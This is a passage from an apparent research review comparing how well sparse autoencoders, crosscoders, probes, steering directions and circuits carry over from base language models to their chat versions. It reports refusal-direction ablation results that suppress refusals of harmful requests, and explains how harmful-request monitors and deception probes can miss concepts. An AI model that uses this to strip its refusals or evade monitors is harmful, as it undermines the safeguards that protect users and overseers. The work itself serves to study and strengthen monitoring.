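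Refusal is one such concept. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested whether SAEs preserve it in Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. They trained two SAEs on the same layer of the chat model, each with 32,768 latents and 400 million training tokens. One was trained on the Pile and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They formatted both datasets with Qwen's chat template, so the Pile SAE was also trained on template tokens.

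On conversations, the standard scores differed only modestly:

| SAE's training text | Loss recovered | Added loss | Explained variance | Active latents per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 96.18% | 0.390 | 81.16% | 57 |
| The Pile | 95.07% | 0.502 | 75.42% | 75 |

They then tested the concept itself, starting from the chat model's refusal direction $r$, the usual difference between average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Putting the same activations through the SAE first gives a reconstructed direction $\hat{r}$:

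$$\hat{r} = \mathbb{E}[\hat{x}_{\text{harmful}}] - \mathbb{E}[\hat{x}_{\text{harmless}}]$$

If the SAE preserves what distinguishes the two kinds of request, $\hat{r}$ should point the same way as $r$ and have a similar length. The conversation SAE's $\hat{r}$ matched $r$ far better in both direction and length. The conversation SAE also represented refusal more compactly, since it took more than 32 latents from the Pile SAE to approximate the refusal direction better than a single latent from the conversation SAE.

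The researchers saw the difference when they examined what the latents fired on. In the conversation SAE, the two latents whose activation rose most on harmful requests fired on the template tokens at the end of such requests, just before a refusal. In the Pile SAE, the corresponding latents fired at the end of the assistant's replies and on newlines, often in text about chemistry. The Pile SAE's closest match to the refusal direction was a broader latent for mentions of harm, which fired on words such as "bomb".

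They also tested the model on 100 harmful instructions after removing a single latent's direction from it. Removing the conversation SAE's best latent suppressed refusals slightly better than removing the refusal direction, while removing the Pile SAE's best latent worked less well. So the conversation SAE had captured something the model uses, and the Pile SAE had failed to capture most of it despite recovering 95% of the loss.

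Kissane and colleagues think the cause is that instructions to do harm are rare on the web, even though text about harm is common. An SAE with a limited number of latents reduces its average error more by using them for common concepts than for rare ones. A much larger SAE might have enough latents to represent refusal, though they didn't test this.

To separate the effect of the training text from that of the checkpoint, they trained two more SAEs on the Qwen base model, again one on the Pile and one on conversations. The SAE trained on the base model with conversations reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the SAE trained on the chat model with the Pile. Its best-matching latent was also closer to that direction. For this concept, the training text mattered more than the checkpoint.

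That is the most direct evidence on the question, but it covers only one concept in a very small model, with one SAE for each combination and no repeat runs to show how much results vary by chance. Kissane and colleagues also cite a claim about Llama 3 8B Instruct that SAEs worked best for chat applications when trained on the chat model using conversations, and less well when either the model or the text was not chat. So the choice of checkpoint may matter even when the SAE is trained on conversations. But a researcher who runs plain text through both checkpoints could score both SAEs highly without learning whether either can find refusal.

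### Existing latents can change their meaning

Base SAEs might transfer because post-training hardly changes the activations. Galichin and colleagues argue that this explanation is incomplete. They ran identical text through base and chat models and picked out the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on depth. On those tokens they calculated two ratios:

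$$\text{ER} = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}(x_{\text{chat}},\, \hat{x}_{\text{chat}})}{\mathrm{MSE}(x_{\text{chat}},\, x_{\text{base}})} \qquad\qquad \text{IR} = \frac{\lvert F_{\text{base}} \cap F_{\text{chat}}\rvert}{\lvert F_{\text{base}} \cup F_{\text{chat}}\rvert}$$

MSE is mean squared error, and $\hat{x}_{\text{chat}}$ is the base SAE's reconstruction of the chat activation. $F_{\text{base}}$ and $F_{\text{chat}}$ are the sets of latents that fire on the same token in the base and chat models. The explained ratio (ER) was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was. The intersection ratio (IR) was between 0.1 and 0.5, so at most half of the latents that fired in either model fired in both.

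They call this feature drift and argue that post-training mostly keeps the old dictionary but changes when its entries fire. The two ratios are suggestive but not conclusive. An ER below 1 is easy to reach on tokens chosen because the two models disagree, and some of the turnover behind the IR could come from weak latents just above or below the cutoff of 100 active latents per token.

Their refusal experiment is stronger because it intervenes on the model. They ranked the latents in the base SAE for layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B by how much more each fired on harmful instructions than on harmless ones. They did this once with the base model's activations and once with the chat model's. The two top-64 lists shared only 5 latents.

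They then combined the directions of each list's latents to approximate the chat model's refusal direction, and tested the result on the chat model:

| Test on the chat model | 64 latents chosen on the chat model | 64 latents chosen on the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Share of safe responses to harmful requests after removing the direction (1.0 before) | about 0.1 | about 0.7 |
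| Share of harmless requests refused after adding the direction | about 50% | under 5% |

The base SAE therefore contained latents that could control refusal in the chat model, but a researcher looking for them on the base model would have picked mostly the wrong ones. This matters because people rely on labels to choose which latents to use. A company might take a public base SAE, find the latents labelled as responding to harmful requests, and monitor those in its chat product. Even if the SAE reconstructed the chat model's activations very well, those latents might no longer match their labels.

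Part of the mismatch may come from the prompt format rather than from training. The chat model received the instructions in its template, and the base model received them as plain text followed by a newline. In practice the format and the training change together, so the risk to a monitor is the same, but we can't tell from this result how much post-training alone changed the latents.

This result does not necessarily conflict with the Qwen experiment, in which an SAE trained on web text handled refusal badly. The Gemma SAE had twice as many latents and five times as much training text, which may have helped, but even with 64 of its latents it only partly matched the refusal direction. Both results are consistent with web-text SAEs scattering refusal across many latents. An experimenter who knows the refusal direction can add those latents back together, but an auditor searching a list of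 latents for one that means "about to refuse" would probably miss it.

### Crosscoders and latents that only look new

If post-training creates concepts that the base model never had, a base SAE can't have latents for them. Researchers look for such concepts with a crosscoder, a single dictionary trained on both models at once. Each latent $j$ has one activation value $f_j$ but two directions, one for each model:

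$$\hat{x}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}} \qquad\qquad \hat{x}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

If the length of $d_j^{\text{base}}$ is close to zero, the latent contributes almost nothing to the base model's reconstruction. Earlier researchers took such latents to be concepts introduced by fine-tuning.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained a standard crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. It produced 3,176 latents that looked exclusive to the chat model. Most of them were artefacts of the sparsity penalty, which for each latent is

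$$f_j\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert_2 + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert_2\right)$$

The penalty can make a shared concept look specific to one model in two ways. If the concept is present but weaker in the base model, training can reduce the penalty by shrinking its base direction to zero, though this slightly increases reconstruction error. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage. The second problem is latent decoupling. The penalty is the same for one latent with both directions as for two latents that each have one direction and fire together, so the crosscoder may split a shared concept into a "base-only" latent and a "chat-only" latent. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with identical directions.

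To detect these artefacts, they checked how well each supposedly chat-only latent could explain the base model's activations. For each latent, they found the multiple of its chat direction that best fitted the base model's reconstruction error and the multiple that best fitted the reconstruction itself, then compared both with the equivalent values for the chat model. A truly chat-only latent should explain almost none of the base model's error, but many of the 3,176 explained much of it, or overlapped with what other latents had already reconstructed.

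They replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which fixes the number of active latents and doesn't penalize the length of a direction. Splitting a concept in two then uses two of those latents instead of one. This crosscoder found fewer latents that looked chat-only, but most of them passed the checks, and it found more genuine ones overall. These include latents for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, and several triggers for refusal. One refusal latent fires on a request for bomb-making instructions but not on a remark about disliking French people, and another does the reverse.

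To test whether these latents matter, Minder and colleagues fed the base model's activations into the later layers of the chat model and measured how far its predictions moved from normal. They then added the chat directions of selected latents. At the start of a response, where base and chat models differ most, the more chat-specific half of the top 3,176 latents closed 50% of the gap, while the other half closed 6%.

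Much of the difference between the base and chat models was on template tokens. About 40% of the chat-only latents fired mainly on them, and replacing the base model's activations only on template tokens worked about as well as adding the most chat-specific latents. This makes the exclusions in the transfer studies more worrying. The 2024 swaps dropped outliers at opening markers and newlines, Galichin and colleagues trained their SAEs without the tokens that mark the start and end of a text, and SAEBench leaves out special tokens. A transfer score that omits some of the positions where chat models differ most from base models will tend to be too high.

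The crosscoder results are consistent with feature drift. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell a new concept from an old one that now fires in different places. Under either explanation, reusing a base SAE on the chat model would cause problems, because the SAE lacks a latent for the new concept or because an existing latent's label is out of date.

### Is the base-to-chat move to blame for SAEs' poor results?

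In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that SAEs did worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts when the test prompts differed from those used to build the detector. The team then made fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

SAEs did worse than probes, but that result doesn't identify the cause. Training on web text or on the wrong checkpoint could be to blame, since the Pile SAE handled harmful requests badly in Qwen. Finding out would take a comparison like the one on Qwen, varying the training text and the checkpoint separately on the same detection task.

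Other evidence suggests that neither factor fully explains SAEs' weak results. *MIB* found SAE features no better than neurons on base models, even though the SAEs hadn't been transferred from another model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on synthetic data with known features, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of them. That experiment involved no post-training or checkpoint mismatch. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that probes built on SAE latents didn't consistently beat simpler baselines under difficult conditions, and warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks.

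Researchers also disagree about how much the detection task shows. Sam Marks, who co-wrote *SAEBench*, argued in the discussion of the DeepMind report that even a perfect SAE might not produce a classifier that generalises better than an ordinary probe. Another commenter pointed out that an SAE's latents contain less information than the activations they summarise, so a probe on the latents starts at a disadvantage. A member of the DeepMind team replied to Marks that it would have been acceptable if the SAE probes had done slightly worse, but a clear gap suggested the SAEs had failed to find the right concept.

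Marks is probably right that the task was a poor test of SAEs in general. But the reply is more relevant to a company that wants to detect harmful requests, because the company needs the dictionary to contain that concept, whatever else is in it. These weaknesses also affect how to judge transfer, because a base SAE may match a native SAE when both have missed the concept the auditor is looking for.

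## Do probes, steering directions and circuits carry over?

Probes for truthfulness, sentiment and harmful requests mostly keep their accuracy when researchers move them from a base model to its chat version. Steering directions for truthfulness also carry over, while refusal directions taken from a base model mostly fail on the chat model. Circuits tend to keep the same components, but post-training can change how strongly those components act.

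A chat model normally has the same layers and activation size as its base, so a researcher can apply a tool built on one directly to the other. The researcher can also fit a map that translates one model's activations into the other's, and use it to convert the tool. A tool that fails when applied directly can still work after conversion, because the map can undo a rotation or shift in the activations.

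### The recovery ratio

Armstrong and colleagues express the success of a transfer as a share of what a native tool achieves:

$$R = \frac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_0}{E_{\text{native}} - E_0}$$

$E_{\text{carried}}$ is the result with the transferred tool, $E_{\text{native}}$ the result with the target model's own tool, and $E_0$ the result with no tool. For example, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct picks the right answer to 34% of the questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. With its own "correctness direction", it scores 78%. If it scored 67% with a transferred direction, recovery would be (67 − 34)/(78 − 34), or 75%. A negative value means the transferred tool did worse than no tool.

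The ratio divides by the native tool's effect, so it means little when that effect is small, and Armstrong and colleagues leave out any target whose own correctness direction adds less than five percentage points. On the ARC science questions, this removed the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, although the same method added 16 and 12 points on their chat versions. The recovery figures for base models therefore cover only the models on which the method works, and they leave out its failure on these two. A researcher testing only the chat versions would also miss that failure.

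### Passing a tool through a fitted map

For each pair of models, Armstrong and colleagues ran both on the same unlabelled prompts and recorded the activation at the last token, scaled to length one. They then fitted a ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights:

$$M(x) = (x - \mu_X)\,W_\lambda + \mu_Y \qquad\qquad W_\lambda = (X_c^\top X_c + \lambda I)^{-1} X_c^\top Y_c$$

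The rows of $X_c$ and $Y_c$ are the source and target activations for each prompt, minus their averages $\mu_X$ and $\mu_Y$, and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. To carry a tool across, they mapped the source activations of the labelled prompts that define it, then recomputed the difference between the class averages in the target's space. This uses no labels from the target model.

The paper's main experiment covers 110 ordered pairs of instruction-tuned models. A smaller one adds the base versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, and tests both the sentiment probe described earlier and the correctness direction. The correctness direction is built from 50 questions by subtracting the average activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the right one. On a new question, the chosen answer is the candidate whose activation lies furthest along that direction.

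They fitted a general map on 5,400 ordinary questions from nine domains. For a second map, they added unlabelled text of the kind the tool reads (256 reviews, or the candidate answers to 200 questions from each dataset). The results below come from a single run.

| Tool | Transfer | Pairs | Recovery, general map | Recovery, with task prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, ARC | Base to its own tuned version | 4 | 44% | 80% |
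| Correctness, ARC | Tuned to its own base | 2 | 34% | 92% |
| Correctness, ARC | Tuned to another model's base | 20 | −63% | 68% |
| Correctness, TruthfulQA | Base to its own tuned version | 4 | 85% | 99% |
| Correctness, TruthfulQA | Tuned to its own base | 4 | 98% | 101% |
| Sentiment | Base to its own tuned version | 4 | 90% | 101% |
| Sentiment | Tuned to its own base | 4 | 107% | 97% |

Across all combinations of base and tuned models, including unrelated models, the map with task prompts recovered 93% to 101% for TruthfulQA and sentiment, and 61% to 92% for ARC. The general map did much worse on ARC, with average recovery below zero for some kinds of model pair. But between a base model and its own chat version, the general map already carried over most of the TruthfulQA and sentiment tools.

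The control passed random directions through the general map. On ARC, these made answers far worse than using no tool, and on sentiment, the probe scored slightly below chance. On TruthfulQA, they recovered between −19% and 23%, so a recovery of 20% there would not be evidence of transfer. The real tools scored well above that.

Armstrong and colleagues tested each tool on at most four pairs of a base model and its own chat version, the pairs that matter most for the two-checkpoint requirement. They also used plain templates such as "Review: … Sentiment:" for these tools, without the chat format that a deployed model receives. Every transfer went through a fitted map, so 99% recovery doesn't show that a company can take a probe from the base model and run it unchanged on the chat model. The company would first need to run the chat model on suitable prompts and fit the map.

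The general map's poor result on ARC seems odd, because its training data included 600 ARC questions. But those questions came without candidate answers, and the correctness direction reads a question followed by an answer. Armstrong and colleagues measure this kind of gap with a coverage score:

$$c = \frac{\lVert \delta_S S_\lambda \rVert}{\lVert \delta_S \rVert} \qquad\qquad S_\lambda = (X_c^\top X_c + \lambda I)^{-1} X_c^\top X_c$$

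Here $\delta_S$ is the tool's direction in the source model. Multiplying it by $S_\lambda$ keeps its components along directions where the map's training activations varied a lot, and shrinks the rest. If the variation along a direction is $s$, the share kept is $s/(s+\lambda)$. A tool lying entirely along a direction with $s = 9\lambda$ has a score of 0.9. If the training activations never vary along the tool's direction, the score is 0 and the map transfers none of it.

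They prove that if the two models' activations correspond linearly on the relevant prompts, the angle $\theta$ between the expected carried tool and the expected native one obeys

$$\sin\theta \le \kappa\sqrt{1-c^2}$$

where $\kappa$ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. With $c = 0.95$ and $\kappa = 1$, the angle is at most 18 degrees. With $\kappa = 3$, the limit is about 70 degrees, which guarantees very little. In practice the score separated good maps from bad ones fairly well. When they carried refusal directions between tuned models, runs with a score of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, and runs below 0.8 recovered 4%.

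### Probes applied unchanged

Du and colleagues applied truthfulness probes from base models directly to chat models, without any map between them. Across six sets of statements, the base model's probe scored between 2.3 points below and 3.8 points above the chat model's own probe on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and between 0.2 points below and 4.7 above on Mistral 7B Instruct. The comparison excludes one checkpoint, an SFT version of Mistral, because results on it were no better than guessing.

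Harmful requests are closer to what a safety team would monitor. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models, three from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 8B. He applied each probe unchanged to the developer's chat version of that base model and to a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the same base on 800,000 examples produced with R1. The training prompts came from XSTest, which pairs harmless questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?" with dangerous ones that use the same alarming words.

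He scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one. Moving a probe to a later model changed its AUC by between −0.011 and +0.027 on XSTest, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on a second set of 2,474 prompts from other sources.

The probes still worked even though further training had rotated the direction from safe to unsafe prompts by 17 to 35 degrees. If rotation by an angle $\theta$ were the only change, a probe would keep a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the separation between the two groups, which is 0.82 at 35 degrees. On the reasoning models, the probes kept 0.88 to 0.98 of the separation. A rotation that looks large can have little effect on a probe, particularly if it turns the direction towards dimensions in which the prompts barely differ.

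However, AUC measures only how prompts are ranked. If post-training raised every prompt's score by the same amount, the AUC would stay the same, but a monitor with a fixed cut-off would flag more requests. Tsatsos also fed the prompts in as raw text, so the test compared checkpoints without the chat template. In the crosscoder results for Gemma 2, much of the difference between the base and chat models was on template tokens, which suggests that the omission matters.

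A probe may also transfer well because it detects something superficial. For example, one that responds to alarming words should work on almost any two models that represent those words. On XSTest, Tsatsos's probes beat a classifier that saw only the text by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC, so they were detecting more than vocabulary. On the second set, the advantage fell to between 0.03 and 0.20. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts in that set that sounded harmful, and this fault transferred between models along with the probes' accuracy.

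The evidence on deception is thinner. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained probes on short true and false statements, with the model told to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person. It tested them on ten datasets of the model's own responses to more complex scenarios. Its main model is the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, so this is native validation. The results are useful for monitoring that model, but they don't show whether a deception probe built on the base version would work.

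### A probe can transfer while the model changes how it answers

A model can represent a property without using it in its answers. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared what six base models and their post-trained versions represent with what they answer. Probes for whether a statement was true, including statements containing "not", scored at or near the maximum in every model. Several of the base models still answered badly, and post-training corrected their answers.

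On a second task, telling German texts written by people from texts written by AI, the change went the other way. Probes could do this, but the models' own answers often ranked the texts in the wrong order, and post-training made the answers worse on average. Sensitivity fell by 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 means that the evidence for the two kinds of text lies one standard deviation apart.

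A truthfulness probe could score equally well on the base and chat models even if only the chat model's answers depend on the information the probe detects. The probe would still work as a detector, but this difference would undermine a claim that both models decide their answers in the same way.

Laubrock also traced where the change happened by copying internal states between checkpoints. From the middle layers onward, the states that transferred the change were at the question and answer cue after the text, not at the text itself. This gives a reason to expect probes that read the end of a prompt to transfer less well than probes that read the text being judged, but Du and colleagues' truthfulness probes read the last token and still transferred.

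### Steering directions

The truthfulness direction transferred as well for steering as for probing. Du and colleagues measured how far a direction shifted a model's answer between "TRUE" and "FALSE", as a share of the largest possible shift. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the shift across the six datasets was 0.62 to 0.88 with the model's own direction and 0.66 to 0.90 with the base model's. The two differed by at most 0.04 on any dataset, and by at most 0.02 on Mistral.

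Steering vectors for mathematics transferred less well. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained vectors to improve maths performance and swapped them between related models, scoring the result with the same formula as the recovery ratio. Vectors from the instruction-tuned version recovered 28% of the native gain on the Llama 3.1 8B base model, and 36% and 38% on the base models of two other families. The paper concludes that the directions are "largely preserved". Recovering about a third of the gain seems too little to support that conclusion, though it is still a real improvement from a vector that can be reused without retraining.

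Refusal is the main failure. Du and colleagues took refusal directions from base models and tried them on post-trained ones, both to induce refusals of harmless requests and to suppress refusals of harmful ones. Putting their refusal rates into the recovery formula gives:

| Transfer | Inducing refusals | Suppressing refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base to Instruct | 8% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B base to SFT | 85% | 0% |
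| Llama 3.1 8B SFT to Instruct | 98% | 64% |
| Gemma 2 9B base to chat | 10% | 11% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B base to chat | 37% | 89% |

The Llama Instruct and Gemma results support Du and colleagues' conclusion that the transfer is poor. In the Qwen model, however, the base direction suppressed refusals almost as well as the native one, an exception they don't discuss. The SFT result is also mixed, although the 0% is less informative than it seems because even the native direction lowered refusals only from 99% to 79%.

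The Tülu project trained the SFT version of Llama, and Meta trained the Instruct version. Neither was built from the other, yet refusal directions transfer between them far better than from their shared base model to Instruct. The two developers' post-training seems to have produced similar refusal mechanisms. A company that has no refusal direction from its own chat model may do better to take one from another chat model with the same base than from the base itself.

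The failure may be partly due to the original tool. The base direction had little effect even on the Llama base model, where it lowered refusals of harmful requests only from 21% to 17%, so it isn't a strong test of transfer. Du and colleagues also chose the best layer and token separately for each model. On Llama, they took the base direction from the fourth-to-last token and the Instruct direction from the last.

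Transfer from chat models to base models works better than the reverse. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that base models' activations line up with the chat model's refusal direction much as the chat model's own activations do. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) tested three base models, which already refused 48% of harmful requests on average, against 90% for the chat versions. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the chat model's direction could both induce and suppress the base model's refusals.

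These results suggest that some base models contain a usable refusal direction, but that researchers can't reliably find it by comparing harmful and harmless requests on the base model alone. That comparison may pick up the subject of the request more than the decision to refuse. The SAE experiments on Gemma 2 showed the same pattern with refusal latents.

Readers of the post objected that Qwen and Gemma may not be base models in the ordinary sense. The developers of the later Qwen2 added instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models to its pretraining, and Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data. *Base LLMs refuse too* includes a partial check using LLaMA 1 7B, whose training data predates ChatGPT. LLaMA also refused about half of harmful requests, often in short, blunt statements. But in Vicuna, its chat version, only the direction from the chat model suppressed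 refusals. Transfer may therefore look better on recent base models partly because their developers have moved some of the chat training into pretraining.

Armstrong and colleagues didn't test refusal on base models, on the grounds that base models don't refuse reliably. Between tuned models, the general map recovered 54% of the native effect in inducing refusals, and adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the map's training data raised this to 102%. A native direction built from the same 32 prompts recovered 97%, so the results don't show that using a map reduces the number of labelled prompts needed. Whether a base model's refusal direction works on its chat version, even with a map, remains untested in this work.

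### Circuits

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) is the oldest of these circuit results and the most favourable to carry-over. It studied entity tracking, the ability to keep track of facts such as which object is in which box, before and after fine-tuning, focusing on models fine-tuned on maths. Mostly the same circuit performed the task in every version, by tracking the position of the correct entity. When the researchers ran the original model's circuit inside the fine-tuned models, it did better than the whole original model. They attribute the gain mainly to better handling of the position information.

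Beating the original model is a weaker result than matching the fine-tuned one. A circuit could improve on the base model's score and still account for only part of what the chat model does. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) uses the stricter comparison:

$$\text{Faithfulness}(C, M) = \frac{F(C \mid M)}{F(M)}$$

$F(C \mid M)$ is the performance of circuit $C$ inside the post-trained model $M$, and $F(M)$ is the performance of the whole model. This version of faithfulness isn't interchangeable with *MIB*'s, because only *MIB*'s subtracts the score with everything knocked out.

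Later studies mostly compare which components matter in each checkpoint. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) studied anchoring, where a number in the prompt pulls the model's estimate towards it. The researchers ranked the connections in base and tuned versions of Qwen and Llama models by their estimated effect and took the top 5% in each. The base and tuned versions shared about 64% to 66% of these connections, while circuits for low and high anchors within a single model shared 66% to 71%. By this measure, post-training changed the circuit only slightly more than changing the anchor did.

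Even when base and chat models share a component, the size of its effect can differ. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in Llama 3.1 8B. Some heads retrieve the answer to a question, and others carry an opinion stated in the prompt, which can lead the model to agree with a wrong answer. Post-training left the answer-retrieval heads almost unchanged, but the ten strongest opinion heads in the tuned model had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model.

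That comparison probably overstates the change, because picking the heads that are strongest in the tuned model favours heads whose effects happened to grow. Across all the early heads, the slope of tuned-model effects against base-model effects was 1.33, which suggests an increase closer to a third. Either way, a researcher who studied only the base model would find most of the right components but underestimate how much a user's opinion sways the chat model.

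*Rewired or Gated?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for conflicts between what a model has learned and what its prompt states. After instruction tuning, the same heads had the same functions, but the models were less likely to accept short statements that contradicted what they had learned. They could still accept a coherent false passage. The paper argues that tools calibrated on a base model "should carry over", so safety researchers could study the base checkpoint and apply their findings to the deployed model.

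Inferring from a preserved circuit that effects are the same size in both models is risky for any tool that depends on effect size. Someone who measured how easily a short false statement misleads the base model would get the wrong answer for the chat model, even if they had correctly identified every head involved. A base-model circuit is a good guide to where to look in the chat model, but the strength of each component needs to be measured again.

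### Could a cheap measurement predict which tools survive?

A direction found in the base model seems more likely to work on the chat model if it is similar to the chat model's native direction. In Du and colleagues' results, the truthfulness directions of the base and chat models were very similar and transferred, while the Llama base model's refusal direction was very different from the Instruct model's and failed to transfer. But measuring this similarity requires finding the chat model's native direction, and a researcher who has done that can use it and has little need to predict how the transferred one would do.

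Small differences in angle are less informative. Tsatsos found that the amount of rotation, which ranged from 17 to 35 degrees, didn't predict how much a probe's accuracy changed. But none of his probes lost much accuracy, so there was little change to predict, and his results don't show what happens at much larger angles.

The coverage score needs no labels from the target model, and apart from the choice of $\lambda$, Armstrong and colleagues compute it from the source model alone. It can show that a map's training data were too narrow, but not that post-training changed the property, because the calculation barely uses the chat model's activations. Even between tuned models, when they held the map's training data constant, the score didn't predict which pairs would transfer refusal well (a rank correlation of −0.05).

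Their other measure does use the target model. They insert the mapped activations into it and calculate how much its next-word predictions change, using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A larger change went with worse recovery, with rank correlations of −0.64 for ARC and −0.53 for TruthfulQA. For refusal the correlation was only −0.35, with an interval that included zero. Choosing the source model with the smallest change raised refusal recovery from 54% to 67%, while the best possible choice would have given 80%. The measure can help a researcher choose between several sources, but it isn't accurate enough to replace a test on the chat model. These figures also come from pairs of tuned models.

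The kind of property a tool targets is probably a better guide to whether it carries over than any of these measures. Truth, sentiment and harmful wording are properties of the text that a base model already needs in order to predict the next word, and tools that read them carried over. Refusing a request and deferring to a user's opinion are behaviours that post-training strengthens, deliberately or accidentally, and for these the base model gave a poor direction or showed a weaker effect than the chat model. Qwen 1.5 is an exception for refusal, and the weak transfer of the maths vectors doesn't clearly fit either group.

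## How should a test across stages be designed?

In a good test across stages, the researcher builds tools on each checkpoint, runs all of them on both, gives the chat model the kind of input users give it, and compares the results with a pass margin set in advance. Each of the studies described so far leaves out part of this.

### The protocol

1. State whether the claim is about a method or a built tool. The researcher should also write down which score they will use and how they will choose the layer and token. Otherwise they can try several options and report whichever looks best.

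2. Choose two checkpoints from one lineage. Model names can mislead here. *Coopshift* (2026), which compares base and post-trained models from seven lineages, notes that the SFT version of InternLM2-7B comes from a model called internlm2-base-7b. The release called internlm2-7b has had extra pretraining, so it would be the wrong comparison. It also helps to record the exact version of each download, as *Answering in the User's Variety* does.

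3. Build a native tool on each checkpoint with the same data and settings, and check that it works before using it as the reference. When Armstrong and colleagues removed Gemma 2 27B's own refusal direction, the refusals stopped but every response became repetitive, so they left that model out of the test.

4. Run every tool on every checkpoint. In the 2024 Mistral-7B swap, the base SAE added 0.10 to the chat model's loss, but the chat SAE added 0.28 to the base model's. Good transfer in one direction doesn't guarantee good transfer in the other.

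5. On the chat model, use the chat template and the model's own replies, and measure loss only on the replies. Post-training normally doesn't train a model to predict users' messages, so its loss on them is a poor measure of damage. On the instructions in the Qwen 1.5 0.5B swap, the base SAE appeared to improve the chat model's predictions, lowering the loss by 0.51, while the native SAE raised it by 2.35. Yet the native SAE explained more of the variance (67% against 55%).

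6. Keep special tokens in the test, since base and chat models can differ most there, and report the results on them separately as well.

7. Add random controls. Armstrong and colleagues compared each carried tool with a random direction of the same size and with a random direction at right angles to the native one. For SAEs, Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, used a copy with its latents' directions shuffled and a copy with random weights.

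8. Repeat over seeds, the numbers that set a program's random choices. For each of five seeds, Armstrong and colleagues drew new prompts for building the tool, new training data for the map and new control directions. They also allowed for the fact that many of their pairs share a model, which made their error bars two to three times wider.

9. Fix the pass margin before looking at any results.

A researcher can also run plain text through the chat model and templated text through the base model, to separate the effect of the checkpoint from that of the text format. The templated run on the base model is only a diagnostic, because the base model may never have trained on the template's tokens. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 trained on instruction data before supervised fine-tuning, but without the special tokens.

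Chanin's controls also show why a test of an SAE needs more than one kind of score. On an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, shuffling the directions left the sparse probing score at 0.857, against 0.858 for the intact SAE. Sparse probing uses only how strongly each latent fires, so it can't detect that the directions are wrong. On RAVEL, where the experimenter edits the model through those directions, shuffling them lowered the score from 0.697 to 0.290. The copy with random weights still scored 0.744 on sparse probing, so a score of 0.75 for a transferred SAE would be almost no evidence that it works.

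### How the margin decides the result

The published figures for Mistral-7B show how much the results depend on the last step. The researchers ran both SAEs on the chat model with plain text, after removing the extreme activations.

| Score on the chat model | Native SAE | Base SAE | Share of native score kept | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 99.01% | 98.85% | 99.8% | 16% |
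| Added loss | 0.08 | 0.10 | – | 25% |
| Explained variance | 69.2% | 60.9% | 88% | 27% |

The last column compares the two SAEs' errors. For loss recovered, for example, the base SAE loses 1.15% of the model's predictive performance and the native SAE loses 0.99%, so the base SAE's error is 16% larger.

If a transferred SAE must keep at least 95% of the native SAE's score, the base SAE passes on loss recovered and fails on explained variance. If its error can instead be up to 20% larger than the native SAE's, the base SAE passes on loss recovered and fails on the other two metrics. It passes on all three with a 30% margin and fails on all three with a 10% margin.

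Loss recovered and added loss are two forms of the same measurement, so they should agree. They disagree because the published added losses are rounded to two decimal places, which turns an increase of about 16% into one of 25%. With a margin of 20%, the result depends on which measure the researcher used.

The choice of tokens matters even more. When the researchers kept the extreme activations in, the base SAE's explained variance on the chat model fell to 32.2% and its added loss rose to 0.14, while the native SAE's scores barely changed. The base SAE then fails every rule above except the 95% rule on loss recovered, where it still keeps more than 99% of the native SAE's score. A researcher who had chosen that rule would pass the base SAE without noticing the drop in its other scores.

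Comparing a tool with the native one isn't enough either, because both may be poor. On the Mistral chat model's own replies, the native SAE raised the loss from 0.16 to 0.46, and the base SAE raised it to 0.49. The base SAE's added loss is 10% larger, so it passes the 20% rule, but both SAEs roughly tripled the model's loss. The rule therefore needs an absolute minimum for quality as well as a relative margin.

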